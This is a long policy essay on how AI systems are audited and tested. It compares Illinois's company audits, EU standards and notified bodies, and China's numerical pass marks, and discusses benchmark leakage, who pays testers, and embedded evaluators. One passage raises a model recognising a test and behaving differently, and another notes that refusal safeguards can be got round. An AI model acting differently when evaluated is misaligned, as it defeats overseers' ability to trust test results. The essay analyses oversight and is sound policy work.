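The Illinois audit and the EU's outside evaluations can correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a developer's framework requires it to ask every new model 200 questions about growing dangerous viruses, and to add safeguards before release if the model answers more than 60% correctly. A new model scores 55%, a safety committee records the result, and the company releases the model without the safeguards.

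Some months later, an auditor reads the test log and the committee's minutes and correctly finds that the company followed its framework. The model could still be dangerous, because a biologist who spends a week with it might discover that it gives excellent practical advice on a step the 200 questions didn't cover. The company could also have broken its framework without putting anyone at risk, for example by skipping its test for a small, harmless update.

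The table shows which measures require an outsider to audit the company and which require one to test the model.

| Measure | Must an outsider audit the company? | Must an outsider test the model? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No | No | January 2026 (California) and January 2027 (New York) |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | No | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
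| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No, they only regulate auditors | No | Criteria due by January 2028, registration compulsory from January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | No | No | Study due 1 November 2026 |
| New York research centre | No | No, but it plans to test models | Launched November 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Yes, for signatories, with two exceptions | Published July 2025 |

Illinois law requires developers only to disclose outside tests of their models, not to commission them. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and each transparency report must summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that involved none could apparently comply by saying so in the report.

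An Illinois auditor might still test a model, because the audit covers compliance with the ban on misleading statements. If a developer publicly claims that its model gives no serious help to bomb-makers, a diligent auditor may want to check that claim. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit without mentioning the model. Most auditors would probably just read the developer's test results.

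### Why audit the company at all?

Companies change their procedures more slowly than they change their models. A developer might release six models in a year under a single framework, with the same safety committee and the same rule about who can stop a release. An annual audit can cover how the company handled all six, while a test result covers only one.

An auditor can also find out whether the company reliably tests its own updates. Outsiders will rarely be able to examine every new version in depth, so much of the protection depends on the developer's staff testing each one, even when a release is late. Records of their decisions remain after the model is gone, so an auditor can review them months later, and staff who know this may be more careful at the time. In terms of the three clocks, a company audit can check whether the developer's own testing keeps pace with its updates, but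 it doesn't speed up retesting.

A developer's practices can still change quickly, for example when a new chief executive dissolves the safety team. Under the Illinois Act, a developer could weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and publish the new framework on 30 March. The auditor would eventually see these changes, but by then people would have been using the model for months. An annual audit suits a company whose practices change gradually, but it is much less useful when they change suddenly under pressure from a competitor.

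The more serious objection is that a developer can set itself an easy standard. Illinois requires the framework to describe how the company approaches each of the ten topics, but does not specify how good the approach must be. In the virus example, the company chose the questions and the 60% threshold, and could have chosen 90% instead.

The penalties make this worse, because a developer that commits itself to strict tests risks a fine whenever it misses one, and it can reduce that risk by promising less. A prudent lawyer would advise vague wording, with "may" wherever the safety team had written "will". The developer could then pass an audit by consistently following its own commitments, even if they were inadequate.

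Supporters of AI audits, including the Transparency Coalition, often compare them with financial audits. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against accounting rules that other people wrote. If companies could define profit themselves, few investors would be reassured by an auditor's confirmation that they had applied their definition faithfully. The Illinois auditor is in roughly that position, because developers set their own safety thresholds.

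Some parts of the Act put mild pressure on developers to write stronger frameworks. Developers have to publish their frameworks, so journalists, rivals and customers can compare them and notice the weak ones. They must also publicly justify material changes and explain how the framework incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, a requirement that will mean more as those standards mature. The audit is still worth having because it checks whether companies keep their promises, and the public learns something important when a company is caught breaking even an easy one. But because a company can pass the audit with a weak framework, a clean report should not reassure anyone who hasn't also read the framework.

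### Proposals that would go further

Several proposals would give outsiders a larger role, but none was law in early December 2026. California lawmakers want independent safety auditors stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported on 8 December. An auditor present all year could notice a change in practice within days, which would remove much of the delay in the Illinois scheme. The Massachusetts Senate's provision for independent evaluation is another of these proposals.

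*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by Transformer, compares the three main proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, only a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

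All three would take the final judgement about a model's safety away from its developer, which answers the complaint about easy standards. They would also make the government's speed matter much more. A late approval under the MONITOR Act would delay a model's release, even if the model were safer than the one already in use, whereas a late audit report in Illinois doesn't delay anything.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audit could continue alongside them. The Illinois agency can also designate a federal law that developers may follow instead of the state's. That law must be meant to address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, and its incident-reporting rules must be at least as strict. It must also require independent audits at least equivalent to the state's, so a law that relied only on government tests of models would not qualify.

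## The standards a system is tested against

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but a tester can't pass or fail a system on those words alone. Somebody has to decide what the system is for, what to measure, what result is good enough, which cases to use and how to run the test. Under the Illinois law, developers make most of these decisions themselves. The EU has asked standards bodies to supply the details for high-risk systems, and China has specified some of the numbers in writing.

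### Turning a legal phrase into a test

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) works through an invented example. A group of employment lawyers in Ontario wants a tool that takes a lawyer's question, searches the firm's legal database and drafts a one-page memo, which a lawyer then checks line by line. EU law would not class this tool as high-risk, but the same decisions arise for high-risk systems.

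The firm first defines how the tool may be used. It may answer only whether a termination clause in an employment contract is enforceable and how much notice a dismissed employee is likely to be owed. Questions must be in English, concern Ontario law and include the relevant dates and facts.

The measure is the share of final memos with a substantive defect. A memo has such a defect if it cites a source that cannot be found, cites a passage that does not support the point, or omits a case that controls the answer. The firm counts defects after the lawyer's review because the reviewed memo is the one it sends out.

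The firm passes the tool only if it is confident that fewer than 3% of final memos are defective and finds no dead citations that survived review. Neither threshold comes from a law or a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method). Reynolds leaves the firm to justify them by the harm a bad memo could do.

The test uses 200 past questions of each kind, taken from files that nobody used while building the tool. Two senior lawyers list the controlling cases for each question before they see any memo, so that the answer key doesn't depend on what the tool finds.

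Finally, the firm sets the test procedure. It freezes the tool's configuration and has the tool draft every memo twice, the second time with similar but irrelevant cases near the top of the search results. Different lawyers review the two versions, and blind scorers count the defects before and after review.

In Reynolds's hypothetical results, 38 of the 200 drafts about contract clauses had defects, but only one did after review, so the tool passes for that use. It fails for questions about notice, where 18 of 200 memos were still defective after review. The result for contract-clause memos drafted with irrelevant cases is inconclusive, because with two defects in only 200 memos, the true rate could still be above 3%. If the firm had combined the scores for ordinary searches, it would have found 19 defects in 400 memos, or 4.75%, and rejected the tool even for contract clauses, where it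 did well.

Published AI test results rarely include every setting another tester would need to repeat the work. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found at least one such setting missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. A law that names a benchmark and a score, but not the test procedure, would therefore leave much room for dispute about which systems had passed.

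### How Europe fills in the details

In May 2023, before the AI Act was final, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk AI. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, prepares the drafts. National members comment and vote on each draft at the enquiry stage, and normally approve the final text in a formal vote. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks the published standard against the Act and cites it in the Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately.

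The resulting presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. For example, a system that follows a record-keeping standard is not presumed to be accurate. The European Commission repeats this limit in its request to the two bodies.

The Commission can adopt common specifications as a fallback under Article 41 of the Act if, for example, the standards bodies refuse a request or deliver late. These specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as the standards. To write them, the Commission would still need people who know how to measure the robustness of a face-recognition system, and many of those people presumably sit on JTC 21 already.

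CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline for the standards, April 2025, and the Commission updated its request that June. The European Parliament says the new deadline was August 2025 and that they missed it too, but a presentation published by the Council of the EU gives the new deadline as August 2026.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional measure to save time. Some late drafts could skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the measure covered six drafts. Skipping the vote probably saves months, but a standard could be published with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

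By then the rules for most high-risk systems were less than a year away, and providers had no standards to follow. In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the European Union cites the late standards as one reason compliance was more burdensome than expected. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025 and estimated that the delay would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, according to Niestadt. Telecoms associations wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place, while the technology association CCIA Europe asked for fixed dates. The EU chose fixed dates, the first in December 2027, so the rules could again take effect before the standards are ready.

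The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. That was almost three and a half years after the original request. The table shows the status of the main standards, with the prefix "prEN" marking a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Mainly about procedures or performance? | Status in late 2026 |
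|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Procedures | Published in July, cited in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Procedures | Enquiry began in May |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Both | Enquiry began in May, publication listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Procedures and design | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Performance | In development |
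| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Both | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Both | In development |
| prEN 18281 and prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating computer vision and language systems | Performance | In development |

The enquiry dates come from CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282*. EN 18286 took about a year to go from the start of its enquiry to the Official Journal. At that pace, the risk management standard would reach the Official Journal around May 2027, and any draft that entered its enquiry after December 2026 would get there after the rules start.

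Standards for general-purpose models are further behind. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. The Commission instead points developers to the Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

Outsiders have trouble following the work because drafts stay confidential until the enquiry stage. After a complaint, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November 2026 to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She found no maladministration, according to the case record accompanying a reply from the European Commission (2026). The Commission has also proposed a new general law on standardisation, which Adach (2026) welcomed in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* on behalf of the open-technology group OpenForum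 Europe. The law is unlikely to pass in time to help with this first set of AI standards.

### Good procedures and good results

EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, including governance, documentation and control over the system's life cycle. It supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything", but the standard changes very little about the accuracy of an AI system. A firm could satisfy every clause and still sell a tool that ranks applicants badly.

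EN 18286 also does not exempt the stadium company in the earlier example from using a notified body. To assess its own face-recognition system, the company needs standards that cover the requirements for the system itself, such as accuracy and human oversight, and those standards were still drafts in early December 2026.

Standards for performance are harder to write. A committee can agree on how to calculate an error rate without agreeing on what rate is acceptable, because a rate that is acceptable for sorting job applications may be too high for refusing benefits. The European standards mostly apply across all sectors, so they are unlikely to include many thresholds. Providers will probably still choose most thresholds themselves and defend them to an assessor, if one is involved.

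Procedural standards age more slowly than technical detail. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that researchers had catalogued many of the attacks that work against AI agents, but too late for the working draft of the cybersecurity standard to reflect them.

### China's pass marks

China has gone further than the EU in setting numerical requirements for chatbots and other generative AI services offered to the public. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* in February 2024. A national standard with nearly the same title, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and continues the approach. The figures below come from the 2024 document.

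| What the assessor checks | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the service refuses questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
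| Whether the training data are acceptable | Not applicable | 4,000 items, read by people | At least 96% acceptable |

The main question bank must cover 31 risks, including discrimination, the leaking of trade secrets, and content that violates "core socialist values". The limit on refusals is sensible, because without it a service could pass by refusing to discuss anything sensitive.

These rules settle several things that the European phrase leaves open. A provider knows what score it needs, and an assessor who finds 870 acceptable answers in 1,000 has to fail the service. But somebody still has to judge whether each answer is acceptable. The provider also builds the question bank and may either assess the service itself or hire a third party, so it has some scope to make the test easy. The test concerns what a service may say, so a chatbot with a perfect score could still be useless or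 unfair at ranking warehouse applicants.

### Tests wear out

A tester can repeat a fixed test cheaply after every update, compare scores from year to year, and check another tester's work. But a fixed test also gives developers a target to train for. Its questions leak into the text that models learn from, and engineers may tune a system until it does well on them, whether or not they mean to cheat.

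In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI tested whether models score higher on a public test than on new problems of similar difficulty. They wrote new problems to match GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, and found that some models' accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on the new ones. The leading models showed little or no drop, so a public test doesn't always mislead, but nobody could have known which scores to trust without writing the new problems.

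Tests also become too easy. Models passed the estimate of human performance on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, in about a year. After that, the test could hardly distinguish a good model from a better one. A pass mark tied to GLUE would have been nearly useless after two years, while the technical rules for lifts stood for about twelve.

A general duty to be accurate does not become outdated in this way, because an assessor in 2030 can demand the methods of 2030 without a change in the law. But the assessor has to decide what counts as accurate enough. Two competent assessors may therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same system, and a provider cannot be sure beforehand what will satisfy either.

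One compromise is to fix the method and the pass mark but keep changing the questions. The Chinese rules partly follow this approach, because they require providers to keep their question banks up to date. A testing body could also keep its questions secret, though this is difficult if the model runs on the developer's own computers, where the developer can read every question. New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the tester has to repeat some old ones to tell whether the system has changed or only the test. All of this needs an institution that will pay for it every year.

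### From a benchmark score to a real use

Even a fresh, well-guarded benchmark may be weak evidence of how well a system will do its job. Reynolds calls the problem "projectibility", meaning whether someone is entitled to extend a result from observed cases to unobserved ones. That depends on the claim, since the same score can be good evidence of how a system will answer similar questions but poor evidence of how it will do professional work.

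When a study is used to support a claim about a different situation, Reynolds compares the two in five respects: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. Any mismatch needs evidence of its own. In the earlier hiring example, the developer's new model changed the object, the rewritten instructions changed the conditions, and the warehouse applicants changed the population.

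Broad labels such as "legal reasoning" make it easy to overlook mismatches between what a test measures and what a system does in use. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. Suppose also that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a tool that has to find the texts itself. A fifth of the reviewed memos could still be wrong if the tool misses a controlling case in a fifth of its searches. Both figures could be accurate despite these errors, because the benchmark did not test searching and the lawyers were looking for invented citations.

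Something similar has happened with real products. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements), arguing that they drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues (2025), whom Reynolds cites, tested two leading tools and found hallucinations in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

An inference can fail even when all five respects match. For example, reviewers might catch 90% of errors on average across several tools. If the highest-scoring tools mostly leave things out, which is harder to notice, while weaker ones mostly invent citations that any lawyer would spot, the average overstates how well review works for the best tools. Comparing descriptions of the two studies would not reveal this without knowledge of how the tools fail.

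A tester can avoid much of this by testing the actual system on the actual task, as the Ontario firm does. The firm's study doesn't show whether the developer's benchmark was any good, but the firm doesn't need to know that to make its decision. The benchmark may still help it choose which tools to test. This is a reason for regulators to set thresholds for a defined use rather than a minimum score on a general benchmark, although somebody then has to prepare a new test for each use.

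An assessor would also need more than an average score from the developer. Reynolds cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who added irrelevant text to benchmark questions for a range of models. Typically, a model's average score moved by less than one percentage point, while its scores on individual questions moved up or down by nearly seven points on average. A developer that reported only the average could truthfully call such a model stable, and an assessor could not tell whether it now got questions wrong that mattered for the job.

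## Who tests, who pays and what testers may see

An assessor who wants a model's answers to individual questions, as well as its average score, must know to ask for them and be able to insist on getting them. Notified bodies, private auditors, non-profit evaluators and government institutes could all do this work, but each is short of AI expertise, independence, legal power or staff.

### Four kinds of tester

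Most notified bodies are already in the business of testing products. Team-NB's *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026), from the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, includes large international firms such as BSI, DEKRA and DNV. A body that has certified heart monitors for twenty years understands how a missed alarm can harm a patient, but it may know much less about how a language model fails. Where EU law requires a notified body's certificate, the provider cannot sell the system without it.

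Private auditors include accounting firms, consultancies and start-ups that specialise in AI. They are used to reading records and questioning managers, which suits the Illinois audit. Their numbers could grow quickly if laws create paying clients. Outside a law like Illinois's, though, an auditor can see only what its contract with the client allows. California will require auditors to register with the state, but registering won't give them any more access.

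Non-profit evaluators of frontier models, such as METR, know those models unusually well. An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need a developer's fees, but it still needs the developer to give it access. The developer could refuse access after a harsh report, so the evaluator has some of the same reasons to soften its criticism as an auditor has with a client.

Government institutes have no clients, and some can draw on secret information about weapons that no private tester could lawfully hold. The British and American institutes test models mainly by agreement with developers. The EU's AI Office has had the power to demand access to frontier models since 2 August 2026, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff a few days earlier (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The July 2026 amendment provides for adequate resources for the office, but "without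 prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money still depends on the annual budget. Governments can also want a national company to do well.

| Tester | Expertise | Independence | Legal powers | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notified bodies | Strong on products and certification, often newer to AI | Independent of the provider by law, but the provider usually chooses and pays them | Can refuse, restrict or withdraw a certificate | An established industry, but probably few bodies designated for AI so far |
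| Private auditors | Strong on records and internal controls, uneven on AI | The audited company usually hires them | Whatever the contract or a state law gives them | Small, but could grow quickly |
| Non-profit evaluators | Often strong on frontier models | Less dependent on fees, but dependent on developers for access | None | Small |
| Government institutes | Strong on some dangerous capabilities | No client to please, but open to political pressure | The EU can demand access, while Britain and the United States rely mainly on agreements | Small |

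All four recruit from the same small pool of people, and developers can often pay them more. A government could double an institute's budget and still struggle to fill the posts, or fill them by hiring away much of the non-profits' staff.

### How a testing company becomes a notified body

Every EU member state must have at least one notifying authority, which assesses, designates and monitors testing bodies. According to the European Commission's *Article 28*, the authority may not sell consultancy or compete with the bodies it oversees. The people who assess an applicant may not also decide on its application. A state can have its national accreditation body do the assessment and monitoring.

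Under the European Commission's *Article 29*, a testing company that wants to certify face-recognition systems would apply to the authority in its own country. It must describe what it intends to assess and include an accreditation certificate if it has one. The Commission's *Article 31* requires the company to be independent of the providers it assesses, their competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the systems. Its managers and assessors may not help design or market such systems, or do consultancy that conflicts with their independence. The company needs liability insurance and enough permanent staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI and data. It can subcontract some work, but it must know enough to judge the subcontractor's work.

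If the company qualifies, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, hence the term "notified body". *Notification*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes this as official communication that a body has been verified and designated. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30 Notification Procedure*, the Commission and the other governments then have two weeks to object if the company is accredited, or two months if it relied on other evidence of competence. The Commission gives the new body a number and adds it to a public list.

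Two organisations may both be entitled to assess AI after proving rather different skills. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's national accreditation body but give their own views, set out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* which standard Europe's accreditation bodies prefer for each kind of assessment. For the biometric procedure in Annex VII, the accreditation bodies prefer a standard for organisations that certify products, because the assessor must examine a particular system's documentation as well as the provider's management. For some boats, radio equipment and other products, they prefer a standard for organisations that audit management systems, with added requirements on product knowledge.

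The competence codes in the July 2026 amendment address part of this problem, because a designation can combine a code for the product or biometric use with codes for the technology. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIV* lists eight technology codes. Five cover machine learning other than generative AI, with one each for structured data, sound, text, images and video, and systems that learn from their environment. The other three cover rule-based systems, generative AI, and emerging technologies, including agents.

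The stadium's face-recognition system would need a body with the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for images and video. If the company later added a language model that explained each match to the steward, the same body might need the generative AI code too. An update can thus take a system beyond what its tester is designated to assess, and the provider would then have to find another body or wait for the current one to extend its designation. The Commission can add or move codes without a new law, which should help when "emerging" technologies become ordinary.

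### How many bodies there are

Member states have probably designated few notified bodies under the AI Act, though the exact number is unclear. A testing company cannot become a notified body in a country that has no notifying authority to designate it. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, but by 17 June 2026 only nine of the 27 had named both, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026). Twelve had made partial progress, and six had named neither.

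In March 2026 the testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first certification body accredited for biometric AI systems under the Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for all three biometric uses. Accreditation is evidence of competence, but a company still needs designation by a member state before it can issue certificates under the Act, even though DEKRA described itself as "authorized" to carry out the assessments. The European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to keep its list of notified bodies up to date, so a provider can check there that a company has been designated before paying it.

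Medical-device testers had warned of a shortage before the amendment. Their association, Team-NB, told the Commission in October 2025 that too few notified bodies would "massively hinder" the Act and delay new products (Taylor, 2025, in *Euro Roundup*). It said the Act would oblige its members to hire specialists, and that very detailed qualification rules would require still more staff. It also said unclear rules would lead developers to submit incomplete applications, which take extra rounds of review. Team-NB wanted the EU to use its members' existing designations, and suggested compensating them for higher costs. The association has an obvious interest in easier designation, but its members know how slow the process can be because they went through a similar one when the EU's medical-device rules changed.

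The amendment gave them much of what they wanted. Bodies already designated under the product laws in Section A of Annex I, such as those for lifts and medical devices, may assess AI in those products without waiting for a separate AI designation. The authority must already have checked, as part of the existing designation, that the body meets the AI Act's rules on independence, conflicts of interest, integrity and competent staff. According to the amendment's preamble, the power to assess AI on this basis lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. The bodies must apply for a full AI designation by 28 January 2028, and can cover both laws in one application where the product law allows it.

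The high-risk rules for AI in products don't start until 2 August 2028, about six months after the 18-month period ends. Until then, the temporary power is useful mainly to providers who want an early assessment. The operative article requires bodies to apply by January 2028 but has no clear rule for those still waiting for a decision that August. If authorities are slow, existing testers could be unsure of their powers when providers first need assessments.

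The shortcut doesn't help with stand-alone biometric systems either, because no existing product law covers them. Their rules start eight months earlier, possibly before the standards that would let providers assess themselves are available. Providers may therefore have to queue for certificates, even if each assessment is quick.

### When the tested company pays

A provider under Annex VII normally chooses and pays its notified body, and the Illinois developer hires its own auditor. In both cases, a tester who fails a client may lose next year's work, which gives even an honest tester a reason to be lenient. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the companies they assess.

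The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays the tester comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain plants to have annual environmental audits, and the plants chose and paid their auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for a random group of plants. The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants.

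The researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants in the treatment group. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, so an auditor could not win business by charging less or pleasing the plant. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

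Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust from chimneys), while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. In the treatment group, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked in both groups were more truthful about the plants assigned to them than about the plants that had hired them. So the main problem was how plants hired and paid auditors, and replacing a few dishonest people would not have solved it.

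Average emissions in the treatment group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. The fall was modest, but the experiment changed only the audits, not the pollution limits or penalties.

The study has two limits as a guide to AI testing. First, the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody knows how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the new pay. Second, a chimney has a true level of soot that another engineer can measure, whereas parts of an AI assessment depend on judgement. A second AI assessor can rerun a test and catch invented results, but two honest assessors may still disagree about whether a provider chose a reasonable threshold. The reforms would probably improve the factual part of an AI assessment more than the judgements.

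### What would carry over to AI

Random assignment seems most practical where there are many similar systems and several qualified testers. Hiring tools might qualify, if the EU ever required outside assessment for them. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a tester picked at random might lack the right expertise or secure computers. Each new tester would also have to learn an unfamiliar system, which would slow retesting. Assigning a tester for a fixed term of perhaps three years would keep most of the benefit, because the company still couldn't replace a tester it disliked.

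The EU already comes close to this for the biometric systems that the AI Office supervises, since the Commission appears to pick the notified body. But the provider still pays that body directly, whereas auditors in Gujarat were paid from the pool. The rule covers few systems, so the EU could try random assignment there at little cost.

In a pooled system, companies would pay into a common fund and the fund would pay the testers. If the fund charges for every retest, companies have a reason to describe a large update as a small one, or to save up several changes for a single assessment. An annual contribution that doesn't depend on the number of tests, perhaps based on revenue, would remove that reason. But it would also make companies with stable products subsidize companies that update every week, so some charge for very frequent testing may be fair.

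Brundage and colleagues want alternative payment models "urgently explored" but do not commit to one. They also propose standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop for a lenient auditor, and compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. People moving between industry and audit jobs, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period. An auditor who hopes to join a developer next month has a conflict of interest even if the audit fee comes from a pool. But cooling-off periods also take people out of a field that doesn't have enough of them. Banning auditors only from auditing their former employers would keep more people available than banning all moves between industry and auditing.

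Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The US Congress created that board in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies pay most of its costs through a compulsory fee, so it is also an example of pooled funding. The AI version could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues want it to innovate as fast as the private sector, but that may be difficult because a government would give final approval to its standards.

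Such a body could adopt the repeat measurements used in Gujarat. It might pick one assessment in ten and have another tester run the same cases on the same frozen configuration. If the developer has kept the old version, this would cost much less than sending an engineer to repeat measurements at a chimney. Repeat testing is probably the easiest of the proposed reforms to introduce first, because it can work even while companies still choose their auditors.

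### From the public interface to the committee minutes

Even an honest, well-paid tester can miss a serious problem if the developer doesn't give them enough access. At the lowest level of access, a tester uses the same interface as any customer, sends the system thousands of questions and counts the bad answers. This is enough to find out whether a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men. But the tester can't tell whether the model or a filter caused the result, or whether the developer replaced the model partway through the test.

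A developer can go further and give the tester a version that stays fixed, an unreleased version or one with the safeguards switched off. In the earlier virus example, if the ordinary model refuses to discuss viruses, a tester cannot easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answer. The difference matters because somebody may later find a way round the refusal.

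Testers with access to a model's internals can see its parameters and the calculations it makes while producing an answer. Using this access, a skilled tester could look for signs that the model has recognised the test and is behaving differently because of it. Training records can show whether the test questions were in the training data. Records of how a company allocates its computing power can reveal a large model that the company had not mentioned.

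The remaining evidence is about how people made decisions. Minutes and emails may show that a safety committee approved a release despite a written objection, and interviews may show why nobody wrote down other objections.

Brundage and colleagues sort assessments into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence an audit can justify. Higher levels involve more access, and the levels also differ in how much the auditor takes on trust and how much of the company it examines.

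AAL-1 matches the best current practice in AI assessment. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company.

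AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require auditors to take still less for granted. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything material. Nobody can do this yet, for both technical and organisational reasons. A company could, for example, show an auditor complete records for five models without mentioning a sixth. The proposal is to fund research and trial audits.

The levels would be useful on the front page of an audit report. A reader who sees "AAL-1" knows that the auditor relied mostly on what the company said, which the reader couldn't tell from the word "independent". A law could also set a minimum level. The Illinois law doesn't, so the auditor and the developer have to work out which materials are "reasonably necessary".

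The EU's notified bodies can insist on seeing the training data, a right many frontier evaluators would like to have, but they may ask for the model's parameters only as a last resort. That order suits a face-recognition system, where unrepresentative photographs are a likely cause of errors, better than it would suit a general-purpose model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have recently let outside evaluators work much closer to their staff. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026 that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own employees' access. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

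OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay.

Embedded evaluators should be able to assess an update faster because they already know the developer's systems and staff. They may also hear about a change before it reaches customers. When updates are frequent, these advantages could help a testing regime keep up more than another set of benchmarks would.

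The AI evaluators have a weaker position than bank examiners, who work for a regulator and whom the bank can't ask to leave. The companies agreed to have the evaluators and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement. Under that arrangement, an evaluator asked to study one risk may have no right to look into another. Even an employee's access would fall short of AAL-4, because most employees of a large company don't know about everything it does.

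The limits on publication are harder for outsiders to judge. Redacting instructions for getting round a safeguard protects the public, but redacting how often the safeguard failed mostly protects the company. A short delay may give engineers time to fix a fault, but after a long one the report could describe a model that nobody uses any more. The evaluator could reduce suspicion by saying how much the company removed and for what kind of reason.

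Evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may also come to share its outlook. Banking has the same problem, and US law makes some senior examiners wait a year before they can take a job at a bank they examined. AI evaluators face no equivalent rule yet. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might be sensible to introduce such a rule before either company offers jobs to many of METR's staff.

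### Why developers keep testers out

Most outside researchers have no such invitation and use the public interface. Of nine AI providers whose terms researchers examined, six had terms that may discourage outside evaluation. Even an ordinary rule against misuse can have this effect, because a researcher testing whether a model will help someone build a weapon has to ask it for that help. The provider's software may then close the account, and the researcher may worry about a lawsuit.

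Developers have good reasons for such rules. They can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal who claims to be one, and criminals would exploit a general exception for research. Developers have stronger reasons to protect internal material. A competitor or foreign government that stole a model's parameters could run the model without its safeguards. Training data may include personal information, and committee papers may describe unreleased products. Each additional person with access is someone a thief could bribe or trick. Helping an evaluator also takes time from the engineers who know the system best.

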